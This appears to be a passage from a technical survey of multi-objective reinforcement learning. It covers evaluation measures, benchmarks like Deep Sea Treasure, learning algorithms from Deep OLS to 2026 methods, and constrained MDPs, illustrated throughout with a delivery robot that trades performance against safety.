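The set in the last row lacks C, so a user who cares only about performance loses one point. Yet it scores better than the CCS on both hypervolume and sparsity. It also has nearly twice the hypervolume of {A, C}, although the two sets are about equally good for users with linear utility functions.

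Even the ranking by hypervolume depends on the reference point. If we move it from (0, 0) to (0, −1), the CCS scores 43 and the set without C scores 42.5. A user with linear utility therefore learns very little from a paper that reports only hypervolume. The operators should first decide whether they have weights, minimum requirements or neither.

### Whether an agent follows the weights

Expected utility assumes that the user always gets the policy in the set that is best for their weights. Many learned agents are single networks that take the weights as an input, and they are not guaranteed to follow that policy when given those weights.

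De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared such an agent with a single-reward agent that ignores weights. In a multiplayer battle game with three objectives, the single-reward agent scored higher on both hypervolume (1.33 against 0.37) and expected utility (2.31 against 1.69). It also had better sparsity, because an agent that always behaves the same way leaves only tiny gaps between its results.

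The objectives apparently hardly conflicted, which left users little to choose between and could explain the hypervolume figure without any flaw in the measure. The experiment rescaled each objective to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 below the worst results, so the highest possible hypervolume was 1.1³ = 1.331. The ordinary agent came so close to this that it must have nearly matched the best observed result on all three objectives at once. It probably did play better, as its hypervolume suggests, but hypervolume doesn't measure whether changing the weights had any effect.

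De las Heras Molins and colleagues measure how an objective's weight affects its return using Spearman's rank correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 if the return always rises with the weight, −1 if it always falls and 0 if it tends to do neither. In Tetris, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.87 for all three objectives. In Snake, it was 0.96 for one objective but −0.66 for another, so putting more weight on that objective tended to lower its return. A high correlation doesn't mean that the policies are good, since an agent could respond to every change in the weights and still play badly.

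### Deep Sea Treasure

The field's best-known test is the submarine task, Deep Sea Treasure, which Peter Vamplew and co-authors introduced in 2011. These are the original treasure values and the fewest steps needed to reach each treasure:

| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

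All ten routes are on the Pareto front of deterministic policies, but only the first and last are in the CCS. For each of the other eight, some mixture of those two collects more treasure in fewer steps on average. For example, the treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps to reach, but a submarine that goes to the deepest treasure in 40% of runs and to the nearest one otherwise collects 50.2 in 8.2 steps on average. The best policy switches from the nearest treasure to the deepest when the weight on treasure rises past 18/141, or about 0.13.

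In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) trained a weighted-sum version of Q-learning on this map, using eleven evenly spaced weights and a discount factor of 0.9. The algorithm found only the two end policies. Shah and Jeewa count these as two solutions out of ten and treat the result as a failure of weighted sums.

Whether it was a failure depends on the measure. The two policies had a hypervolume of 777.66, which is 97% of the front's 801.84. Their sparsity was 343.79, compared with 8.76 for the front. Their maximum utility loss was zero because they made up the entire CCS at this discount factor. Users with linear utility functions would therefore lose nothing, but a user who wants the best treasure within ten steps would get 1 instead of 16.

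Pareto Q-learning found nine of the ten solutions in Shah and Jeewa's "true" front. The missing one, the treasure worth 24, is dominated when rewards are discounted and so doesn't belong in the front. With a discount factor of 0.9, a treasure of 24 after 13 steps is worth 24 × 0.9¹² = 6.78, while a treasure of 16 after 9 steps is worth 16 × 0.9⁸ = 6.89. The smaller treasure is better on both objectives, so the discounted front has nine policies.

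Results on Deep Sea Treasure are also hard to compare because researchers use different maps. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) redesigned the map because the original has only two policies in its CCS. In the new version, each treasure is the best choice for about 10% of weights. MO-Gymnasium defaults to a convex map with treasure values that Runzhe Yang and co-authors published in 2019, and offers the concave map as an option. With Yang's values, a weighted-sum method in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) found eight of the ten policies, and according to the paper, better-chosen weights should find all ten. A weighted-sum algorithm may therefore be able to find the whole front on the convex map, but it cannot do so on the concave map.

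The original task is also very small, and nothing in its environment is random. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) count 60 positions and four actions, so Q-learning needs a table of only 240 entries. They propose a harder version, with up to 355,740 state-action pairs, in which the submarine accelerates and saving fuel is a third objective.

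### Other tests and the shared toolkits

MO-Gymnasium's *Grid-World* list includes several other small tasks. In resource gathering, the agent collects gold or gems, and enemies have a 10% chance of killing it. In the fruit tree task, it makes up to seven left-or-right choices to reach one of up to 128 fruits, each with values for six nutrients. *SURFACE* (2026) still uses both tasks along with Deep Sea Treasure.

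*SURFACE* gives another example of two measures ranking methods differently. On Deep Sea Treasure, an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-III had the highest hypervolume, 1.09 against 1.04 for the paper's own method. But the paper's method did better on the average distance from points on a reference front to the nearest solution found, with 0.026 against 0.335 for NSGA-III.

Continuous-control tasks use simulated bodies with joints, such as an ant, a swimmer or a one-legged hopper. *FairDICE* (2025) uses D4MORL, a collection of six tasks in which agents learn from recorded runs. Five have two objectives, typically speed and energy use, and the sixth, a hopper task, has three. The measure of energy use is based on the sum of the squared control signals.

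For a long time, differences between published results could come from the code as much as from the algorithms, because many researchers did not release or maintain their code. Shah and Jeewa credit Florian Felten and co-authors with addressing this in 2023 through two shared libraries, MO-Gymnasium for test problems and MORL-Baselines for algorithms. De las Heras Molins and colleagues say the available toolkits are still slow, which limits most studies to a few simple tasks and short training. They released a faster toolkit, PufferMO.

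### Harder fronts and more objectives

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 19 problems in which an agent allocates a city's resources to demands such as food banks. At each step, the agent can add or remove one unit of production. The designer chooses the formulas for the objectives, so the front can have almost any shape. The main experiments compared four learning methods that take weights as input.

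**Non-convex fronts.** When the objectives had sudden jumps, the methods approximated the front less well than on a smooth problem, and their results varied more between training runs. The paper's own agent also had difficulty with non-convex fronts, although it maximised a smoothed Tchebycheff function, which is less limited by their shape than a weighted sum. This is partly because a tiny change in the weights may require a completely different allocation, which is hard for a network to learn.

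Replacing weighted sums does not guarantee better results. In Shah and Jeewa's second task, which has three objectives and an unknown front, weighted sums reached a hypervolume of 71.4, while the Tchebycheff function reached only 49.

In one problem, a sparse objective gives no reward until production exceeds five units. The agent should produce either well over five units or none, but it often stopped in between, using up resources for no reward. Many of its policies scored zero on this objective, though only one such outcome can be on the Pareto front.

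On three problems with five objectives, only 16%, 9% and 22% of the policies produced by a method with high hypervolume were undominated by others in the same set. Most users who entered their weights would therefore have received a policy worse than another the agent could have offered. Hypervolume doesn't reflect this because dominated policies don't change it.

On one of the largest problems, with 100 demands and 100 resources, a network designed for graphs reached a hypervolume of 33.7 million, compared with 7.9 million for a standard network. But its ordering score, a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over objectives, was 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the standard network. A score of 0.5 presumably means no relationship, so the agent with the graph network found much better policies but hardly followed the weights.

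### The lack of realistic safety objectives

None of these tests has a safety objective much like the delivery robot's. The closest are the 10% risk of death in resource gathering and a five-cell bottle-delivery task from research on agents that avoid side effects. Most of the control tasks include a survival bonus, but this mainly rewards the simulated body for staying upright.

In the resource gathering benchmark, about one in ten encounters with an enemy harms the agent, so it has many chances to learn from the harm. A delivery robot might have a serious collision only once in 10,000 deliveries. An evaluation of 100 deliveries would then miss it 99% of the time, and a careless policy would usually get the same safety score as a careful one. Benchmark designers have also already decided how to score each harm, but the robot's operators would have to decide this themselves.

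Jiang and colleagues let users write their own objectives, but these are formulas for how much the city produces. Testing risk-aware decisions would require uncertainty in the environment, which they leave to future versions.

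## Learning the policies when the environment is unknown

Linear support repeatedly calls a solver that returns a best policy for given weights. An exact solver needs a model of the environment, including the probability of every next state. The delivery robot's designers are unlikely to have one, since nobody can write down how likely a pedestrian is to step into its path. Without a model, the solver has to be a learning algorithm. Each call then takes experience, often thousands of practice runs, and the policy it returns may not be the best one for those weights.

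### Deep OLS Learning

In 2016, Hossam Mossalam and co-authors were the first to combine linear support with deep learning, in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used deep Q-learning as the solver and called the result Deep OLS Learning.

An ordinary Q-network takes a state as input and outputs one number for each action, which estimates the return from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. OLS needs more than that, because it calculates corner weights from value vectors, not from weighted scores. Mossalam and co-authors therefore gave the network one output for each combination of action and objective. For a robot with four actions and two objectives, that makes eight numbers instead of four. After a step with reward list r that leads to state s′, training moves the estimate towards a new target:

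Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a*), where a* is the action a′ with the highest w·Q(s′, a′)

The weights w determine which action comes next, but the network learns the value of each objective separately.

Nearby weights often have similar best policies, so training a new network from scratch for every corner weight would be wasteful. Two versions of the algorithm instead start from the network trained at the nearest earlier weights. Full reuse copies the whole network, while partial reuse copies everything except the last layer, which is reset to random numbers. With partial reuse, the network keeps what it has learned about recognising states but has to relearn the values.

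One test task was mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the objectives are time and fuel. Its CCS has only two policies, and every version came close to it within two calls. The other task was Deep Sea Treasure, with treasure values changed so that all ten routes belong to the CCS. The network received the submarine's position either as coordinates or as a small image of the map. Partial reuse gave the best results over five runs. Full reuse sometimes left the network stuck in a policy that had been optimal for the earlier weights.

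The error fell as training increased to 4,000 episodes (complete runs of the task) per call but rose again at 10,000, which the paper attributes to overfitting. At 4,000 episodes per call, finding a CCS of ten policies could take up to 19 calls, or 76,000 episodes, even though the map has only 110 squares.

### A gap that nobody notices

OLS calculates possible gains by assuming that the best score found at each tested weight is the best achievable. Deep Q-learning doesn't guarantee a limit on its error, so *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the calculation only as a rule of thumb.

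Suppose the delivery robot's first two calls find A and C, as before. The third call, at equal weights, should find B, but training gets stuck and returns A.

| Weight on performance | Best possible score | Score found | Policy returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | A |
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | C |
| 1/2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | A |

A is already in the set, so OLS marks equal weights as tested. Nothing else is in the queue, because the corners at 1/3 and 2/3 only appear once B is known. The algorithm stops with {A, C}, having calculated a possible gain of zero at every weight. The true loss at equal weights is 1.0, but the output does not show it. Full reuse makes this failure more likely, because it could copy only the networks that learned A and C.

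This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee for approximate solvers, because the solver's error and the set's loss are both 1. But the guarantee doesn't help the operators, because they don't know the solver's error.

The operators could train several times at each corner. If each run independently has a 70% chance of finding B, the probability that three runs all miss it is 0.3³, or about 3%. But the operators don't know the 70% figure either, and a shared flaw, such as too little exploration, could make all three runs fail.

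Errors in evaluation can also have the opposite effect, making OLS count a policy it already has as new. If training returned A but estimated its value as (1.2, 8), its score at equal weights would be 4.6 instead of 4.5, so OLS would add it as a new policy and test a new corner at about 0.51. This mistake would help, because training would get another chance to find B.

### Combining policies in each state

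An agent can try to make better use of the policies it already has instead of retraining. The method comes from research on transfer, which studies how to reuse old solutions for new tasks. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) showed in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* that one version of the transfer problem is equivalent to finding a CCS.

In this version, each step produces a list of features φ, and every task's reward is a weighted sum of them. The successor features of a policy are the discounted feature totals it can expect after taking action a in state s:

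ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

If the features are the rewards for the objectives, ψ is the same vector that a Deep OLS network estimates, and tasks differ only in their weights.

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) uses these vectors to combine policies. In every state, the agent calculates the weighted value of each action under each known policy and takes the action with the highest value:

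action in state s = the a that maximises [the largest w·Qᵢ(s, a) over all known policies i]

GPI compares the policies in the set at every state, instead of picking the best one before the run starts, so the agent can follow different policies in different states.

The earlier example with two depots shows why this helps. At equal weights, the fast route is better from the north depot and the careful route is better from the south. Suppose the robot has learned only two policies, one that is careful at both depots and one that is fast at both. GPI picks the action with the highest weighted value, which is the fast policy's action at the north depot and the careful policy's action at the south. It therefore produces the missing third policy without further training.

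If the values are exact, GPI is at least as good as every policy in the set, for any weights, but it may be no better than the best of them. With {A, C} at equal weights, it is guaranteed to score at least 4.5, and whether it reaches B's 5.5 depends on how the policies differ from state to state. When the values are learned, taking the highest of many estimates favours those that are too high.

#### Full and partial sets

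Alegre and colleagues proved two theorems about GPI. The first is that if the known policies form a CCS, GPI is optimal for every choice of weights. This follows because the set already contains an optimal policy for any weights, and GPI can't do worse than that policy.

The second theorem covers partial sets. Suppose each known policy is optimal for the weights on which it was trained, and that picking the best one loses at most ε₁ at any weights. Then the loss with GPI is at most the smaller of ε₁ and

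2φₘₐₓd / (1 − γ)

where φₘₐₓ is the largest possible length of the feature vector in one step and d is the greatest distance from any weights to the nearest trained weights. This limit is useful in principle because it doesn't depend on unknown policies, but it is loose. With φₘₐₓ = 1 and γ = 0.9, no weighted return can exceed 10. If training covers performance weights of 0, 1/2 and 1, the greatest distance is about 0.35 and the limit on the loss is about 7.1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take more than 140 evenly spaced weights. And the theorem doesn't apply to the failed run above, because A is not optimal at equal weights.

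#### SFOLS, GPI-LS and GPI-PD

Alegre and colleagues built these ideas into SFOLS, which chooses weights in the same way as OLS and combines the resulting policies with GPI. They tested it on three tasks:

- **Deep Sea Treasure.** After training only three policies, GPI recovered the entire CCS.
- **Four rooms.** The agent collects three types of object in a grid. A competing method that always trains on the worst-case weights was ahead for the first five policies but then stopped improving, while SFOLS continued to improve.
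- **Reacher.** A simulated robot arm has four target positions. SFOLS solved the task after five policies, and its competitors had not matched it after three times as many.

In another test, the weights changed without warning every 10,000 steps. Combining the SFOLS policies required no retraining and always gave returns similar to or higher than those of the other methods. An ordinary deep Q-network struggled to readjust after each change.

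In 2023, *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* introduced GPI-LS and GPI-PD. GPI-LS also uses GPI to decide which weights to train on next. GPI-PD adds a learned model of the environment, so the agent can practise on simulated steps as well as real ones. Newer papers still often use both methods as baselines and report mixed results for them.

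### One network for all weights

Training a separate network for each policy takes a lot of computation when the CCS is large. The alternative is to train one network that takes the objective weights as an additional input. Axel Abels and co-authors took this approach in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for problems where the weights change during learning. Each update trains the network on both the current weights and earlier ones, so that it doesn't forget the old trade-offs.

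In 2019, Runzhe Yang and co-authors published the envelope method, which shares information between weights more directly. In ordinary Q-learning with weights as an input, the target for weights w uses only the network's predictions for w. The envelope update also searches its predictions for other weights:

Q(s, a, w) ← r + γQ(s′, a*, w*), where a* and w* maximise w·Q(s′, a′, w′) over all actions a′ and weights w′

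Suppose the robot is learning with a weight of 0.4 on performance. For the next state, the network predicts a value of (1, 8) when given this weight and (5, 6) when given a weight of 0.6. At the weight of 0.4, these vectors score 5.2 and 5.6, so the envelope update uses (5, 6). If the network has found B at one weight, the update can spread it to other weights where B is also better. This is similar to GPI, with the network's behaviour at different weights replacing separate policies. The update can also spread predictions that are too high.

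#### When relabelling makes the network forget

Many such networks learn from stored experience, and some methods try to learn more from it by relabeling it. If the robot acted under weights of 0.5 and 0.5 but collected three times as much performance as safety, the algorithm stores the run again with weights of 0.75 for performance and 0.25 for safety. The idea comes from tasks where an agent has to reach a goal, because a run that misses the goal is still a correct example of how to reach the place where it ended.

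Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that hindsight relabelling often does harm. They tested four algorithms, including GPI-PD and Lu and colleagues' CAPQL, in 36 combinations of algorithm and simulated control task. Relabelling made results worse in 19 combinations, by up to four standard deviations, and better in only one.

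A trade-off the agent happens to achieve may not be good for any weights. For example, if a hopping robot shuffles forward and falls over, its behavior is not what someone who values that mix of speed and energy would want. After many such episodes, the network trains mostly on a narrow range of weights and gets worse at the rest.

The usual relabelling formula also replaces negative totals with zero before calculating the weights. If an objective is a cost, its total is always negative, so its new weight is always zero. For example, if a delivery robot's safety score counted collisions as negative numbers, safety would have zero weight in all of its relabelled experience.

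Bonin and colleagues measure the damage as the share of weights at which utility falls below 90% of what a reference set achieves. For the robot, losing B from {A, B, C} would push utility below that threshold for performance weights between about 0.43 and 0.58, or 15% of the range. In their experiments, the share was 69% with relabelling and 6% with a blend of three quarters of the requested weights and one quarter of the achieved ones. The blend also repaired 16 of the 19 harmed cases. The measure needs a good reference set, so it can compare two training methods but can't reveal a policy that both missed.

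### Populations of policies

Other methods train many policies side by side. PGMORL, which Jie Xu and co-authors introduced in 2020 for robot control, keeps a population of policies, each with its own network. It uses a prediction model to estimate where further training would be most useful and chooses the next weights accordingly. MORL/D, a framework by Florian Felten, El-Ghazali Talbi and Grégoire Danoy, uses decomposition, which splits the task into several single-reward problems with different weights.

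C-MORL (2025) first trains several policies in parallel at fixed weights. It then fills the gaps between them by maximising one objective while keeping the others above set limits. Starting from B, for example, it might maximise performance while keeping safety at 3 or above. Among the robot's six policies, this gives E, which no weighted sum would select.

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the second stage is closer to a weighted sum than it appears. They say the implementation turns each limit into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalties during training, so at any given moment the learning algorithm is still maximising a weighted sum.

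They also say that the original results for the population methods PGMORL and C-MORL counted the steps of only one of the six to eight parallel processes, and that the methods therefore used six to eight times as many steps as reported.

### Algorithms from 2026

#### D³PO

Ambadkar and colleagues' algorithm, D³PO, trains a single network that takes the weights as input. The algorithm modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. PPO estimates each action's advantage, or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. It makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Once an action's probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, PPO stops moving it further in that direction.

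Most methods combine the objectives before this step. If an action has an advantage of +2 on performance and −2 on safety, equally weighted advantages sum to zero and the policy doesn't change. Ambadkar and colleagues found that this cancellation removed 50–65% of the total size of the advantages on some tasks, and they regard it as a main cause of poor results. D³PO applies PPO's limit to each objective separately before applying the weights.

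The cancellation figures are weak evidence on their own, because for someone who weights the objectives equally, +2 on one does offset −2 on the other. The paper's analysis shows that the order of combining and limiting the advantages makes no difference until the limit takes effect. Suppose an action has become 30% more likely, which is past the limit, and has advantages of +2 on performance and −1 on safety. Combined at equal weights, the advantage is +0.5, and PPO doesn't change the probability further. With separate limits, the performance term stops having an effect, but the safety term still lowers the probability. The change therefore adds a restraint on updates where the objectives conflict.

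The second change is a penalty that discourages the network from behaving in the same way at different weights. For weights w and slightly different weights w′, the penalty is

(difference in behaviour − α × distance between w and w′)²

where the difference in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This fits tasks in which the best policy changes gradually with the weights. It fits the delivery robot less well, since B is the best policy for every performance weight from 1/3 to 2/3 and the penalty would push the network to vary its behaviour there for no benefit.

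The table shows expected utility after five million steps, counted the same way for every method. PreCo, another single-network method, adjusts the learning updates when objectives conflict.

| Task (objectives) | CAPQL | MORL/D | PGMORL | PreCo | C-MORL | D³PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (2) | 228 | 82 | 234 | 233 | 231 | 248 |
| Hopper (3) | 158 | 81 | 86 | 162 | 151 | 176 |
| Ant (2) | 216 | 76 | 81 | 214 | 134 | 398 |
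| Ant (3) | 136 | 76 | 59 | 120 | 109 | 222 |
| Humanoid (2) | 311 | 108 | −47 | 367 | 354 | 556 |
| Building control (9) | 3,310 | timed out | timed out | timed out | 3,440 | 3,500 |

D³PO had the highest score on every task, but its lead over the next-best method ranged from 2% on the building task to 84% on the two-objective ant task. GPI-LS isn't in the table because it didn't finish any of these tasks within five days. On two tasks with discrete actions, GPI-LS came second, behind D³PO and ahead of C-MORL.

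In shorter runs on the humanoid, expected utility was 511 with both the penalty and the separate limits, 383 without the penalty, and 287 without the separate limits. Removing either one also shrank the set to a single point.

#### A Pareto coverage set from one network

Weighted sums give a network no reason to learn compromises such as (3, 7), which at best ties with A and B. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function:

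u(V, w) = −τ log Σ exp(wₖ(Iₖ − Vₖ)/τ)

Here I is an ideal point at least as high as any achievable value on each objective. For a small τ, u is close to minus the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. Suppose the robot's ideal is (7, 8), with weights of 0.2 on performance and 0.8 on safety. The largest weighted shortfall is 1.2 for A, 1.6 for B and 0.8 for an equal mixture of the two, which is worth (3, 7) and is the best choice. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the best choice is a mixture worth (3.4, 6.8). A weighted sum would select A in both cases.

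Kubo and colleagues prove that each choice of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, and that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in that vector as long as no weight gets too close to zero. Going through the weights therefore covers the whole Pareto front. The proofs apply to finite models in which policies may randomise.

Their algorithm, CMDPI, reaches the best vector through a series of ordinary weighted problems:

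1. Calculate how much a small gain on each objective would raise u at the current policy's values, and use these slopes as temporary weights.
2. Improve the policy for these weights, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.
3. Repeat from step 1.

In the example with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, B's larger shortfall is on safety, so the temporary weights would push the robot towards A, and from A back towards B. The penalty makes the robot approach (3, 7) gradually instead of jumping between A and B. After k rounds, the remaining loss in utility is at most proportional to 1/k.

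There is no such proof for the neural-network version. In tests on eight discrete-action tasks, with two million steps and eight training runs per task, it had the best average rank of six methods on hypervolume, at 1.75. PCSAC, a simpler variant of the same approach, came second at 3.00. On expected utility, it led PreCo by only 3.12 to 3.38, well within the margin of error. This is roughly as expected, because additional compromises increase hypervolume but are of little use to people with weighted-sum utilities.

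For continuous actions, Kubo and colleagues used only PCSAC, because the full update is difficult to run stably with them. Among methods that learn a model of the environment, PCSAC had an average rank of 1.25 after 500,000 real steps, compared with 1.75 for a version of CAPQL. GPI-PD came last, at 3.00.

#### Routed ensembles

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) trains a small set of policies, a middle ground between one network and a large population. The algorithm draws weights at random, collects runs and calculates how well each policy would score on each run at those weights. It assigns each run to the policy with the highest score and trains each policy only on the runs assigned to it. This keeps experience that suits one trade-off from interfering with learning another.

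Their theory measures conflict by comparing how often the best policies for different weights visit each state and action. The conflict coefficient Γ is 0 if they all visit the same ones equally often, and at most K − 1 for K policies. The total utility lost during learning grows at most in proportion to

H√(C(1 + Γ)T)

apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the length of a run, T is the number of runs and C measures how hard the environment is to explore. Two policies that never visit the same states have Γ = 1, which raises the limit by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

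The theorem assumes that, from the beginning, every policy the learner tries visits states and actions in the same proportions as some mixture of the best policies. An agent that doesn't yet know the best policies will rarely do this. The theorem also covers an idealised algorithm that acts on optimistic estimates of how good each policy might be, not the algorithm used in the main experiments. But it correctly predicts when routing is useful. In a small test, routing made no difference when Γ was 0 and helped more as the goals moved apart and Γ rose to 1.

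On three simulated robots, routed ensembles had a higher hypervolume than GPI-LS, by 3% on the half-cheetah, 22% on the hopper and 10% on the ant. The half-cheetah and ant differences are within the margin of error. Assigning runs at random to the same number of policies gave clearly worse results on the half-cheetah, so the improvement there came from the routing and not just from having several networks. Three to five policies worked best. On Deep Sea Treasure, routed ensembles found all ten solutions, while the envelope method found only one.

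Results from different papers are hard to combine. Zhang and colleagues obtained scores for GPI-LS on three continuous tasks, but it failed to finish any of them in Ambadkar and colleagues' tests. PGMORL had an expected utility of 86 in one paper and 4 in the other on what appears to be the same three-objective hopper task. Each group ran its competitors' algorithms itself and found its own method to be the best. Comparisons within a paper are more informative, especially those that remove one component at a time.

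### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Experience needed | Networks to store | At weights not used in training | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep OLS Learning | one training run per call | one per policy | best stored policy | complete set if every run succeeds |
| SFOLS and GPI-LS | fewer runs, because GPI fills some gaps | one per policy | at least as good as the best stored policy, if values are exact | optimal with a full set, loose limit with a partial one |
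| Weights as an input | one run shared by all weights | one | depends on how well the network generalises | finite models only |
| Populations | many runs in parallel | up to hundreds | nearest or best stored policy | no limit on what training misses |
| Routed ensembles | shared among a few policies | about three to five | best stored policy | limit on total loss under strong assumptions |

Single networks need less experience and memory than populations of networks, and this advantage probably grows with the number of objectives. Ambadkar and colleagues report that their single network used up to 99% fewer parameters than a population, and that three of the five methods they compared it with timed out on the task with nine objectives. A robot that learns on real streets needs to limit how much experience it uses, though one that learns in a simulator may not.

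**New weights.** A stored policy is easier to check than a network that takes the weights as an input. Once the operators have measured policy B's value as (5, 6), they can calculate its score for any weights without another test. The network can behave differently at every setting, and the earlier Snake experiments showed that raising an objective's weight can even lower its return. The operators could test the network at, say, 21 settings and allow only those. They would then have the equivalent of 21 stored policies and keep the savings in training.

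None of these methods shows how much better the best undiscovered policy might be. In the failed run, testing A and C more thoroughly would confirm their values of (1, 8) and (7, 2) but would not reveal that B exists. The operators would need an upper limit on the score at equal weights, but a learning algorithm only shows the scores it has reached.

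## Safety as a limit instead of a weight

Operators can prioritize safety in three ways. They can give it a large weight, so that it takes many points of performance to make up for one lost point of safety. They can set a limit, such as an expected safety of at least 3, and maximize performance within it. Or they can rank safety strictly above performance, so that performance only decides between equally safe policies.

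For the delivery robot, a weight of 0.8 on safety and a strict ranking both select policy A, worth (1, 8). With a lower limit of 3 on safety, the operators could instead use B, worth (5, 6), which has five times as much performance as A and is still 3 points above the limit.

A limit is also easier to choose than a weight, because operators can set it directly to the level of safety they require. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that even experts have no straightforward way to relate a weight to the value of the resulting policy.

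### Constrained problems

A constrained Markov decision process is an MDP with one reward to maximise and a limit on each of the others:

maximise V₀(π)
subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ, for i = 1, …, m

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Safety research usually sets a maximum cost, but a maximum cost of 25 is the same as a minimum safety of −25. The limits apply to expected values, so single runs can violate them.

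The table shows the highest performance the delivery robot can achieve at different limits.

| Minimum safety | One policy from the CCS | Any of the six policies | Mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 (C) | 7 (C) | 7 (C) |
| 3 | 5 (B) | 6 (E) | 6.5 (¼ B, ¾ C) |
| 5 | 5 (B) | 5 (B) | 5.5 (¾ B, ¼ C) |
| 6 | 5 (B) | 5 (B) | 5 (B) |
| 7 | 1 (A) | 1 (A) | 3 (½ A, ½ B) |

If safety must be at least 3, only A and B qualify among the three policies in the CCS, and B has the higher performance, at 5. E, which is outside the CCS, also qualifies, with a safety of 3.5 and a performance of 6. A mixture that runs B a quarter of the time and C the rest of the time performs better than either B or E. Its performance is ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 7 = 6.5, and its safety is ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 2 = 3, exactly at the limit.

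### A linear program over visit frequencies

If the designers know the transition probabilities, a computer can solve a constrained problem directly, without trying weights. The unknowns are the visit frequencies φ(s, a), which give the share of time steps that the agent spends in state s taking action a. For long-run average rewards, Luo and Pappas use these conditions to describe all the frequencies that some policy can produce:

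- No frequency is negative, and together they sum to 1.
- The agent enters each state as often as it leaves it: Σₐ φ(s′, a) = Σ φ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), where the sum on the right covers all states and actions.

Average performance is the sum of φ(s, a) × r₀(s, a) over all states and actions, and average safety has the same form. Both are therefore linear in φ, and each safety limit adds one linear inequality. Discounted problems also have a linear program, in which later visits count for less and an extra term accounts for the states where runs start. Once the program has found the best frequencies, the policy takes action a in state s with probability φ(s, a) / Σ φ(s, a′), where the sum covers all actions in s.

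*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which a patrol robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

There are six combinations of place and action, and one optimal solution gives each a frequency of 1/6. The robot then spends a third of its time in each place and chooses each action there with probability (1/6)/(1/3) = 1/2.

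### The multiplier is a ratio of weights

A learning algorithm without a model can't write down this program. Most algorithms replace the limit with a penalty instead. For the delivery robot, they maximise the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = performance + λ × (safety − 3)

where λ is a non-negative number, the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term −3λ is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises performance + λ × safety. Dividing by 1 + λ turns this into an ordinary weighted sum with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on performance and λ/(1 + λ) on safety. The multiplier is therefore the weight on safety divided by the weight on performance. According to *CSPO* (2026), one popular algorithm uses the rescaled version to keep training stable when λ is large.

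| λ | Weight on performance | L for A | L for B | L for C | L for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

B and C tie at λ = 0.5, which corresponds to the corner weight of 2/3, so training there could return B, C or any mixture of them. Just above 0.5, training returns B, which performs 1.5 points worse than the best mixture. Just below 0.5, it returns C, whose safety of 2 breaks the limit. No fixed weight therefore reliably produces the policy the operators want.

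In practice, algorithms adjust λ during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violations, which rises when the policy breaks the limit and can fall when the policy is safely within it. For the delivery robot, λ would keep moving around 0.5 and the policy would alternate between B and C, so the policy the operators end up with would depend on when training stops.

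### What zero duality gap means

For any λ, the highest value of L is an upper bound on the performance of policies that meet the limit. Such policies have a safety of at least 3, so their L is at least as high as their performance. At λ = 1, for example, the highest value of L is 8, so no policy that meets the limit can have a performance above 8. The lowest bound is 6.5, at λ = 0.5, and the mixture of B and C has exactly that performance.

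The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best achievable performance. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero whenever rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The proof looks at how the best performance p(c) depends on the limit c:

1. Take two limits and a best policy for each.
2. Average the visit frequencies of the two policies. Some policy has exactly these averaged frequencies, because the possible frequencies form a convex set.
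3. This policy's safety is at least the average of the two limits, and its performance is the average of the two performances.
4. So p at the average limit is at least the average of p at the two limits, which makes p a concave function. A standard theorem then gives a gap of zero.

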